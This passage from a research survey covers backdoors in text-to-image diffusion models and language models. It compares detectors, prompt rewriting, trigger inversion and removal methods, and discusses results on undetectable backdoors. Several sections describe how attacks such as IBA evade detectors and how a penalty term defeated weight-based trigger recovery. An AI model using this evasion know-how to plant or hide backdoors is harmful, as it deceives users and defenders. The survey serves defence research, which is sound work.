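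The prompt's score is its largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the values below the 75th percentile. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, that average is 1.0 and the score is 4. Without the last word, the score would be about 1.2.

The first step is enough because the caption has the most influence while the picture is still almost pure noise. Zhai and colleagues showed this by switching between a triggered and an untriggered prompt partway through generation. In their examples, the trigger took effect if it was present in the early steps, even when the untriggered prompt was used for most of the process.

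Skipping the later steps also saves time. NaviT2I has to check about six words per caption in the MS-COCO test set, which takes about seven single steps. On the same graphics card, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33.0 for UFID.

The team measured detection with AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. Across eight attacks, NaviT2I averaged 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for the better version of T2IShield and 69.3% for UFID. NaviT2I's lowest scores were 85.5% on EvilEdit and 89.7% on BadT2I with the trigger "I like this photo." When the trigger is a sentence, its effect is spread over several words, so removing one word reveals less.

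### Learning how the model handles ordinary prompts

Two detectors from 2026 start with clean prompts and flag whatever departs from them. SET, which Li and colleagues introduced in April, deliberately disturbs the model and measures its response. It multiplies the cross-attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first normally receives 73% of the weight. With $\lambda=7$ it receives 99.9%, and with $\lambda=0.2$ only 55%. SET uses five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20 and records how far each one moves the layers' output during the first five denoising steps. A small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, converts each prompt's measurements into a point. It learns to place most clean prompts inside a sphere, and SET flags any prompt that falls outside.

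The team gives a mathematical reason why this could work. For factors $\lambda$ near one, the average squared change in the output is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ measures how sensitive a group of prompts is to the disturbance. If triggered and clean prompts have different values of $\Gamma$, their curves separate. However, the proof assumes this difference instead of deriving it from the backdoor. The team also acknowledges that the factors it uses are far from one, where the approximation may be poor.

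SET's results are good but sensitive to its settings. Its average AUC over five attacks was 95.1%, compared with 85.0% for NaviT2I. This fell to 44.5% with 1,200 clean training prompts instead of 1,000, and to 61.8% with 800. Probing seven denoising steps instead of five lowered it to 68.3%. The team explains that too few clean prompts describe normal behaviour poorly, while extra ones can enlarge the sphere, but this hardly accounts for such abrupt changes. The team also used triggered prompts to compare settings, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have these.

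Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), published in September, follows the picture as it forms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, summarise each denoising step in a list of numbers $r_t$. These describe the cross-attention, the half-finished picture and the predicted noise. A small network learns from clean prompts to predict the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. For a new prompt, the detector measures the error

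$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\|r_{t+1}-\hat{r}_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. It averages the error over short windows, five steps long in the main tests, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole process could hide a brief disturbance.

Suppose the network's prediction is always within $\eta$ of the normal next step, and the backdoor moves the actual step a distance $\delta$ away from the normal one. The prediction error is then at most $\eta$ for a clean prompt and at least $\delta-\eta$ for a triggered one. The triggered error is guaranteed to be larger only when $\delta$ is more than twice $\eta$. An attack that disturbs each step only slightly could keep the error within the normal range.

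The detector works best when it combines its three kinds of measurement. Against BadT2I, it classified 63.5% of prompts correctly using attention alone, 59.5% using the half-finished picture and 58.7% using the predicted noise, but 99.0% using all three. The middle third of the denoising steps was the most informative. NaviT2I gets its signal from the first step, but the two findings are compatible, since a trigger can alter the neurons' activity immediately and take longer to change the picture.

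NDDL can also help identify which words form the trigger. It replaces each word of a flagged prompt with several words of little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks whether the score drops. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this found the exact trigger in 98.8% of prompts with single-token triggers and 89.2% of those with sentence triggers.

### How the detectors compare

The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly in the NDDL tests. STEDF is another recent detector, which Li and colleagues say looks for patterns in the weights and across the denoising steps. STEBA is an attack that uses the trigger "A Object:". The first five columns of figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last is for version 3.5, which has a different kind of denoising network.

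| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA | Rickrolling, version 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% | not tested |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% | not tested |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 91.2% |

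The NDDL team ran all these tests itself, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack, so guessing would score 50%. UFID scored below that on version 3.5. Zhai and colleagues also tested UFID on that version and found it no better than guessing. They explain that small changes in a prompt affect the model's output so strongly that even triggered prompts give varied pictures.

Teams report very different figures for the same older detectors. For T2IShield on EvilEdit, the NDDL team measured an AUC of 85.8%. The better version of T2IShield scored 57.8% in the NaviT2I team's tests and 45.0% in the SET team's. NaviT2I's developers reported a score of 85.5% for it on EvilEdit, while the SET team reported 70.8% and the NDDL team 95.5%. In each of the three studies, the detector being introduced had the best average.

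The choice of prompts may explain some of the spread. The NDDL team used prompts from real users, while the other two teams used photo captions. For EvilEdit, Zhai and colleagues chose 1,000 captions about cats, added the trigger to half of them and, of those, kept only the ones that set off the backdoor. In the SET study, Li and colleagues compared triggered captions about cats with clean captions about anything, so a detector could do well partly by responding to cats.

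### What an alarm means when triggers are rare

Tests in which half the prompts contain a trigger can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million prompts, it would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones but also flag 9,999 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Classifiers that check finished pictures have the same problem.

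In general, if a share $p$ of prompts contains a trigger, the detector catches a share $q$ of those and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{qp}{qp+f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is this small, false alarms matter much more than missed triggers. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more triggered prompt, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real.

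Published thresholds are often much looser than this. NaviT2I flags any prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, which is the assumption behind the method, about 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold, or 115,000 in a million. When Zhang and colleagues ran T2IShield and UFID on an unmodified Stable Diffusion model, the detectors flagged between 6% and 15% of prompts, presumably all false alarms because the model had no backdoor.

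A service could run a fast detector on every prompt and a slower one only on the prompts the first flags. If each wrongly flagged 1% of clean prompts and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.01% of clean prompts. In practice, the share would probably be higher, because both may flag the same oddly worded prompts.

False alarms also do less harm if the service doesn't refuse the prompt. It could reword a flagged prompt and generate the picture anyway.

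### Rewriting every prompt

Some defences reword every prompt, without first checking for a trigger, to try to break any trigger it contains. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called textual perturbation. It replaces foreign lookalike letters with ordinary ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations (so "white cat" might become "white gato"), and adds or deletes random characters. In one example, dropping a letter from "beautiful car" made a backdoored model draw a car again instead of a dog.

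The method lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to zero for Rickrolling and for a backdoor planted with Textual Inversion. For VillanDiffusion, which changes the denoising network, the trigger still worked 28–30% of the time. The team chose different settings for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

Studies disagree about whether the defence harms pictures from ordinary prompts. In the team's own tests, FID improved after rewriting, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 for Rickrolling, but FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. Zhang and colleagues call the defence impractical because it badly degrades pictures for clean prompts. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares several authors with the original, reports the same problem. Random edits can turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan".

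PEPPER uses a language model to rewrite the prompt as a description that is far from the original in meaning but would look similar as a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte". A close synonym may not be enough, because a backdoor can also affect words similar in meaning to the trigger. In one EvilEdit model, "pretty neko" still produced the zebra tied to the trigger "beautiful cat". PEPPER also adds small details, since some triggers work less well in long prompts.

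PEPPER compared several ways of rewriting prompts for an EvilEdit model with the trigger "mb pen", and used CLIP and GPT-4o separately to check whether the images showed the target.

| Method | Success according to CLIP | Success according to GPT-4o | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, strongest setting | 100% | 100% | 48.6 |
| Simple paraphrase | 100% | 99% | 11.2 |
| Textual perturbation | 63% | 32% | 85.1 |
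| PEPPER | 1% | 0% | 38.0 |

PEPPER stopped nearly all the attacks with less than half the FID of textual perturbation. Its FID was still more than three times that of a simple paraphrase, which preserved picture quality but had no effect on the backdoor. This suggests that a rewrite has to differ a lot from the user's wording to avoid this trigger.

With longer prompts, PEPPER reduced the success rates of Rickrolling and Textual Inversion to zero, but a VillanDiffusion backdoor with the trigger "latte coffee" still worked 81% of the time, as measured by CLIP. Adding UFID reduced this to 9%. EvilEdit worked between 1% and 5% of the time in the same test, but this is weak evidence for the defence, because Chew and colleagues found that the attack rarely worked in long prompts even without it.

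Rewriting prompts affects every user, including those of a model with no backdoor. A user who wants a generic hot drink may not mind getting a beige beverage, but one who asks for a particular person, product or building would probably object to the change, because few other descriptions would produce the same picture.

### Attacks that avoid the detectors

IBA, which uses a rare sentence structure as its trigger, is the clearest test of deliberate evasion because Zhang and colleagues designed it with the detectors T2IShield and UFID in mind. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector caught. The row for the unmodified model appears to show false alarms.

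| Model | T2IShield, map differences | T2IShield, covariances | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.64% | 6.34% | 15.42% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.75% | 93.75% | 86.25% |
| Rickrolling | 88.75% | 78.75% | 64.25% |
| BadT2I | 10.00% | 6.00% | 40.50% |
| EvilEdit | 4.00% | 1.00% | 4.00% |
| IBA | 3.00% | 0.50% | 0.75% |

The detectors flagged IBA's triggered prompts less often than prompts given to a model with no backdoor. UFID fails because adding, removing or moving a word can switch the backdoor off, so the altered prompts produce varied pictures. T2IShield fails because the attack also trains the attention maps to look normal. Without that part of the training, the simpler version of T2IShield caught nearly every triggered prompt. EvilEdit evaded both detectors almost as well, though its developers describe no effort to evade them.

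IBA's sensitivity to wording should also make it easier to disable. Rewriting every prompt would often break the sentence structure the attack relies on, even if the defender didn't know about the backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues describe IBA's resistance to textual perturbation as competitive with other attacks.

Later detectors had mixed results. In the SET tests, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 92.9% for SET on the IBA attack and 54.9% for NaviT2I, which is close to guessing. SET ranked the prompts well, but it classified only 64.9% of them correctly because the boundary it had learned from clean prompts was misplaced for this attack.

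T2IShield's covariance test scored 5.5% on the same attack. A score so far below 50% means that IBA's triggered prompts nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones, so a detector that flagged unusually normal scores as well as abnormal ones might catch them. Both SET and T2IShield may also have responded to the prompts' unusual grammar rather than to the backdoor. Running the same prompts through a clean model would help show which.

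NaviT2I's developers tried to defeat their own detector. They trained a backdoor to respond to Bible-style language, but it worked only 28.5% of the time and was triggered by 16.3% of clean prompts. They suggested that the denoising network may be poor at recognising features such as style. IBA avoids this difficulty because its backdoor is in the text encoder, which handles grammar before the denoising network receives anything. NaviT2I's developers also tested an attack that trains the model to keep its neuron activity steady, and reported that NaviT2I still worked.

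T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I have therefore faced attacks designed specifically against them, though NaviT2I's developers designed the attacks on it themselves. The SET and NDDL papers report no such test, and NDDL's comparison doesn't include IBA either. Chew and colleagues leave open whether PEPPER would withstand such an attack. They point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to work in long prompts, which would remove one of the weaknesses PEPPER relies on.

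Hydra and STEBA test evasion less directly. Wang and colleagues list reliable triggers and good pictures for ordinary prompts as the attacker's goals for Hydra, and don't mention avoiding detectors. According to the NDDL study, STEBA is meant to plant a backdoor with less computation and memory. It was still the hardest attack for every detector to catch in that study's main comparison. On SDXL, NaviT2I classified 70.8% of STEBA's prompts correctly, NDDL 97.2%, and STEDF 83.3%, though STEDF comes from the same paper as STEBA.

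None of these studies tested a detector or a rewriting defence on a backdoor that an outsider planted only by supplying data. The NDDL and SET studies describe BadT2I as data poisoning, but the attacker in BadT2I runs the training. The closest case is the Textual Inversion backdoor in the 2024 study by Chew and colleagues. It came from training on mismatched captions and pictures, but the attacker still needed more than data.

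A backdoor from poisoned web data could be easier to detect, because no extra loss term would keep the model close to normal. It could also be harder to detect if the trigger changed the picture only slightly or only some of the time.

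## Can a defender find an unknown trigger and remove it?

A defender who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor from the model itself fairly easily, as the fine-tuning experiment by Zhai and colleagues showed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try trigger inversion, which means working backwards from the model's weights or behaviour to look for it.

### How many strings there are to try

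Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's tokenizer, which has 49,408 entries. Two of them mark the start and end of a prompt, which leaves 49,406 for an attacker, so there are $49{,}406^n$ possible triggers of $n$ tokens. Suppose that a defender adds each trigger to a test prompt, and that generating and checking a picture takes two seconds on one graphics card.

| Trigger length | Possible strings | Time on one card | Time on 1,000 cards |
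|---|---|---|---|
| one token | 49,406 | 27 hours | 99 seconds |
| two tokens | 2.44 billion | 155 years | 8 weeks |
| three tokens | 121 trillion | 7.6 million years | 7,600 years |

If the check needed only the first of 50 denoising steps, the search would be about 50 times faster. Two-token triggers would then take three years on one card, but three-token triggers would still take about 150,000 years.

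One picture per string can also be too few, because the BadT2I backdoor that turns dogs into cats works only about two times in three, and only if the test prompt mentions a dog. A random string such as "rhWPpSuE" probably splits into more than three tokens.

Gradients can shorten the search. The defender chooses a loss $L$ that is low when the picture resembles a suspected target, and starts with an arbitrary string. If $e$ is the embedding of the token in one position and $e'$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

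$$L(e')\approx L(e)+(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $\nabla_e L$, and a dot product estimates how much each token replacement would change $L$. For a three-token string, the program can score all 148,218 single-token replacements this way. It generates pictures for the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats.

The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is usually a large one. The search also depends on partly correct triggers lowering the loss. If one correct token out of three moves the picture toward the target, the gradient can lead to the other two. But careful attackers train the model to ignore fragments of the trigger, as Zhai and colleagues did with "I love diffusion". The loss may then stay almost constant until the prompt contains the whole trigger.

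### Why an unknown target makes the search harder

The loss also requires a target. In the image classifiers that Karim and colleagues studied, a backdoor makes the model choose one label from a fixed list, so a defender can run one search per label. A generator has no such list, since the target could be any face, object, patch or style. The defender can guess likely targets, such as nudity or a well-known politician, but probably wouldn't think of a zebra in place of a dog.

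A defender can't identify a trigger just by searching for strings that change the picture a lot, because many harmless strings do too, including "watercolour" and the name of every painter whose style the generator can imitate. Hughes, Xing and colleagues make the same point about language models in a post on the forum LessWrong. Putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much like a backdoor, but nobody needs to remove it. They conclude that a defender has to know the attacker's objective.

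Even a defender who correctly guesses the target image may not find the trigger. If the target is a celebrity's face, the search will probably find the celebrity's name first, then nicknames and descriptions, all of which also produce the face in a clean model.

### Triggers in the starting noise

Elijah and TERD, two defences for diffusion models, are a poor fit for triggers in the text, as Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*. Both defences were built mainly for models that turn noise into pictures without a prompt. In those models, the trigger is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the starting noise, which makes the model produce the target image.

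A noise trigger is a grid of numbers, so a program can use the gradient to adjust each number slightly, without jumping from one token to another as it would for a text trigger. The defender also knows what clean starting noise looks like, because the sampling procedure draws it from a fixed distribution. Elijah looks for the shift in distribution that the trigger causes. *Backdoor Sentinel* lists TERD among the methods that reconstruct the trigger pattern. With a text trigger, the starting noise is normal, so it contains no pattern to reconstruct.

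A defender could make the search continuous by looking for a vector instead of a string, but finding one that produces the suspected target would prove little. In their work on concept erasure, Lu and colleagues learned vectors that made models draw concepts whose names no longer worked as prompts, although nobody had planted a backdoor. The defender's vector may therefore have nothing to do with a trigger, and it may not correspond to any string a user could type.

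### Removal with a known trigger

Most methods for removing a text backdoor assume that the defender already knows the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a backdoored model still draws normal pictures when the trigger is absent. Its method trains the model to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as it does to the same prompt without it. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output, but here the model imitates its own.

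The training loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared difference between the noise predictions for the two prompts, and $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the squared difference between their cross-attention maps. The clean prompt has no map for the trigger, so the team needed a substitute. They tried random noise, which spreads the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which reduces it to zero; and the map of a random word.

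They tested the method on two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One added a patch to the corner of the picture, and the other made the picture black and white. People judged 100 pictures for each. The table also gives the CLIP-IQA score, which rates how good a picture looks (higher is better).

| Method | Patch removed | Quality, patch model | Style removed | Quality, style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
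| none | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| distillation without attention maps | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| distillation, noise as trigger's map | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| distillation, black image as trigger's map | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| distillation, random word's map | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |
| training on the original pictures | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| concept erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |

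The headline rates of 100% and 93% come from different settings. A defender who didn't know the kind of target would have to pick one setting, and the black image would be the safer choice. Attention maps alone aren't enough. When the team set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves out the noise predictions, the method removed nothing.

By this measure, distillation caused no loss in quality. But the comparison is with the backdoored model, whose score the patch may have lowered, and the team gives no score for a clean model. CLIP-IQA also doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt, so it could miss damage to how the model responds to ordinary words.

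A defender who knows only part of the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. The full trigger for the patch backdoor was "New Trigger". Training with only "New" removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. The test covered only this two-word trigger, and partial knowledge might help less if an attacker trained the model to ignore fragments of the trigger.

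Spatial attention unlearning, the method of Jha and colleagues, also requires the trigger. It has four main steps:

1. Generate pictures with and without the trigger, and average the latent representations of each group. The difference between the two averages shows what the trigger adds.
2. Compare a new picture's latent representation with this difference to find the affected regions.
3. Replace those regions with the corresponding parts of the latent representation from the clean prompt, and make a weaker correction around them.
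4. Blur the result slightly to hide the joins.

This removed the patch from all of the more than 100 pictures the team tested and raised the CLIP-IQA score from 0.650 to 0.702. It only partly corrected the black-and-white style, because a style covers the whole picture and leaves no single region to replace. The team gives no removal rate for styles.

A more basic weakness is that the third step uses the latent representation for the clean prompt, which the defender obtains by leaving out the trigger. A defender who can do that could generate the clean picture directly and skip the other steps. The published steps also correct individual pictures and include no change to the model's weights, so anyone who ran the model without the correction would still have the backdoor.

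Deleting a known trigger from every prompt is a strong alternative to changing the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared both methods on six backdoored language models. Deleting one token of the trigger reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5%, while editing the weights reduced it to 10% and lowered accuracy slightly more. An edit has the advantage of staying with the model when somebody copies it, whereas every service that runs an unedited model has to filter prompts itself.

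### Removal with one caught prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* can check a prompt for a trigger the defender doesn't know, but it can find the trigger only if the prompt contains it. Its detector compares the model's noise predictions at neighbouring steps of generation. These are normally similar, but a trigger can cause a sudden jump, which the detector measures as the squared difference between the two predictions. It flags the prompt if any jump after a chosen starting point exceeds the average for clean prompts by more than a set limit. The limit is between 2.5 and 6 standard deviations, depending on how much the predictions normally fluctuate at that step.

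Across five attacks, this method classified 86.1% of prompts correctly, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I, but its accuracy was only 74.4% for EvilEdit and 74.9% for the DreamBooth attack. The defender also has to measure clean prompts at the same guidance scale that users choose, because detection became much worse when the two scales differed.

For removal, the defender takes one flagged prompt $c$ and has a language model write 100 longer versions. These add details but keep all the original words, so they also keep the trigger, wherever it is. A second generator, the reference model, draws a clean picture for each version, and the backdoored model draws a bad one. The defender adds noise to both pictures and trains the backdoored model with

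$$L=\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{ref}},t,c)-\epsilon\|^2+\lambda\cos\!\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{ref}},t,c),\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{bad}},t,c)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean picture. The second pushes the model's predictions for the clean and bad pictures in different directions to disrupt the route to the target. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found jumps. It takes 50 steps, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

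The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here compares pictures for ordinary prompts with those of a clean model.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, token | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.9 | 42.4 |

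Ordinary pictures got worse in three of the four models, by 11% to 22%. The average FID stayed nearly constant only because the DreamBooth attack had already damaged the fourth model's ordinary pictures, and training on clean ones repaired much of that damage.

Restricting the training to the suspicious steps helped. With 50 training steps spread over the whole denoising process, the sentence backdoor still worked 41.8% of the time. Increasing this to 200 steps cut the success rate to 0.3% but raised FID to 50.6.

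The reference model only has to draw a normal picture for the flagged prompt. It can be a different kind of generator. It can also have backdoors of its own, because two independent models are unlikely to share a trigger.

Catching the prompt is harder, because somebody has to use the trigger while the detector is running, and the detector has to flag it. If nobody uses the trigger until the attacker returns in a year, the defender has no prompt to catch before then. If a model has several backdoors, the defender would presumably need to catch a prompt for each, and Hydra put 500 trigger-target pairs into one model.

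### Reading a trigger from the weights

The best evidence on recovering a trigger that nobody has used yet comes from language models, and the results seem to conflict. Khilar recovered part of the trigger for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors in his main test. Hughes and colleagues found recovery hard even though their defender knew what the attacker wanted.

Khilar never runs the suspect model. His method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token:

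$$\sigma(k)=\|(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{trusted}})\,x_k\|,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector that token $k$ sends into a layer. Khilar measures it on the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning taught the layer to react to one token, $\sigma$ should be large for that token. But harmless fine-tuning also affects some tokens much more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the values of $\sigma$ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts from $\sigma$ its average $\mu(k)$ over pairs of clean fine-tuned models and divides by the standard deviation $s(k)$. In a test of three backdoors, this correction raised the number of recovered triggers from zero to three.

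The method scans the early layers and returns the token with the highest $z$. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. The 14 backdoors used six phrases, because Khilar trained several models with each. He fixed the method before the test, so the result is more convincing than a perfect score on the examples used to develop it would be.

The method was tested under favourable conditions, though. The models had fewer than 500 million parameters, the task was to name capital cities, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Attackers who know the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added $\sigma$ for the trigger to the attacker's loss as a penalty, the method failed on both phrases he tried, and the backdoors still worked every time.

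Hughes and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added each of about 12,000 tokens separately to harmful requests to see which made the model comply. The planted trigger often had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In one model, the trigger's success rate ranked only in the middle. Fine-tuning had apparently made the models easier to manipulate in general.

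GCG, a gradient search similar to the one described above, found strings that made the models comply but never found the planted trigger. The trigger was recovered 42% of the time by a method that also measured the curvature of the model's response, meaning how a token changes the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing.

The methods differ mainly in what the defender has and knows. Khilar assumes the defender has the model from before fine-tuning and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's objective. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender knows the objective, and they search by examining the backdoored model's behaviour, without subtracting an earlier version of the model.

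Having an earlier version of the model also answers part of the argument that defence is impossible without a known objective. The earlier model already responds to "Respond Spanish:", so fine-tuning doesn't have to create that response, and subtracting the earlier model should largely remove it. The response to a planted trigger is new, so it should remain after the subtraction.

Other differences make the comparison less direct. Khilar counts finding a single token of a trigger phrase as success. He also used unusual phrases, while the triggers in the post include "pls" and "biden", and he expects his method to be weaker on common tokens. Neither study tried its method on the other's models.

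### Would this work on an image generator?

Khilar's idea should suit some attacks on image generators well. In EvilEdit's simplest form, the attacker changes a cross-attention projection from $W$ to $W^*$ using the trigger's vector $c_{\text{tr}}$ and the target's vector $c_{\text{ta}}$. From the formula given earlier, the difference acts on any token's vector $c$ with strength

$$\|(W^*-W)\,c\|=\frac{\|W(c_{\text{ta}}-c_{\text{tr}})\|}{\|c_{\text{tr}}\|^2+\lambda}\,|c_{\text{tr}}\cdot c|$$

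Only the last factor depends on $c$. Among vectors of equal length, the trigger's vector gives the largest value, so a defender with the original projection could rank every token and expect the trigger near the top. The search would take one matrix multiplication per token, without generating any images. This conclusion comes from calculation rather than experiment. A phrase such as "beautiful cat" would complicate the search because each word's vector depends on the words before it.

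Defenders would often have the original model, because many models on sharing sites are altered versions of public Stable Diffusion releases. A LoRA adapter is even more convenient, since the file already contains the difference in weights. With Textual Inversion, the defender could list the entries added to the tokenizer's dictionary.

The method would need changes to find many of the triggers used against image generators. Khilar's rule keeps only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters, which would exclude a zero-width space, an emoji and "42". SemBD and IBA don't depend on any single token, so ranking tokens might reveal little about them. A developer who trained a generator from scratch on poisoned web data may have no clean earlier version to subtract.

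The searches by Hughes and colleagues are easier to adapt to a generator with a suspected target, but their main difficulty remains. They found many strings that removed a language model's refusals, and a search for a celebrity's face would similarly find many ordinary descriptions of the celebrity. The defender could again use a clean model, discarding every string that also produces the face there and examining the rest.

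### What an attacker can hide in principle

A powerful enough attacker can give at least some models a backdoor that no practical test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves loans. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

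An attacker can hide a trigger in any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input's small details contain a valid signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, someone who can only submit inputs can't find one on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing some working triggers doesn't help them make new ones. This guarantee doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the model's internals.

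A stronger result covers such a defender, but only for certain kinds of simple network. One kind, based on random Fourier features, draws the weights of its first part at random and trains the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but secretly chooses the "random" numbers. No efficient program, even given all the weights and the training data, can tell the resulting model from one trained with truly random numbers. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem, Continuous Learning With Errors, is hard, which cryptographers support by relating it to well-studied lattice problems. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer assumes that a different problem is hard.

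Neither result shows that a backdoor from poisoned data is undetectable. The attacker in these proofs runs the training and controls its random numbers or the finished network, while someone who only uploads pictures has no such control. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition because earlier defences can find statistical traces of it, but they base this judgement on experiments, not a proof. Their theorems also cover only classifiers whose inputs change slightly, not generators that respond to a string in a prompt.

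Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more direct argument about poisoned data. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose a training procedure can install this rule from a set $S$ of labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of such examples can run the same procedure and check when the resulting model misbehaves:

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

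$B$ is 1 when the backdoor activates. If the attack works reliably, $h_S$ must agree with the rule $V$ on most inputs, so the defender has reconstructed the rule. The attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is easy for the model to learn but too hard for a defender. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the model and the defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither could learn a rule built from a hard cryptographic problem.

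The argument assumes that the defender has already found the backdoor, which is the hardest part of the work. If the attacker used 250 triggered examples and 250 clean ones, the defender may need as many of each, correctly labelled, and could not collect that many triggered prompts without having found the backdoor. Kaneko says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. It also covers only poisoning through false labels, which excludes clean-label attacks, where the captions are truthful, and direct edits to the weights, such as EvilEdit.

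### Searching the data instead of the model

A developer who has kept the training data can search it for the trigger. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned pairs to plant a rare string, that string will appear in 250 captions. A program can count every word and short phrase in 500 million captions without generating any pictures, which is far easier than trying billions of strings on the finished model.

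Counting alone would produce many false alarms, because product codes and photographers' names are also rare strings that accompany similar pictures. Records of where each picture-caption pair came from would help to distinguish these strings from triggers. A product code probably appears on many shops' websites, while an attacker's string may appear on only a few sites or in one contributed dataset. A useful record would include the web address or supplier, the collection date, a hash of the picture and the training runs that used the pair. Once a trigger is known, the developer could find every caption that contains it and examine other pairs from the same sources.

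This wouldn't catch everything. An attacker can spread poisoned pairs across many sites, and a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", doesn't stand out in a caption. Hughes and colleagues also point out that an attacker inside the developer's organisation could delete the poisoned examples after training.

Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, can narrow the search. Suppose a developer has 64 of them and learns of a trigger that works in the last one. If the backdoor persisted once the model had learned it, the developer could test the middle checkpoint and keep halving the remaining range. Six tests would identify the first checkpoint in which the trigger works. The poisoned pairs may have entered training earlier, since a model may need to see many of them before it responds to the trigger.

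An earlier checkpoint can also serve as a reference for methods such as Khilar's and as a starting point for retraining. If the poisoned pairs arrived in an update, the developer can return to the version before it, remove the suspect pairs and repeat only the update. If they were in the original collection, the developer may have to retrain from scratch, which Jha and colleagues consider impractical as a general defence because of the computation required and the size of the datasets.

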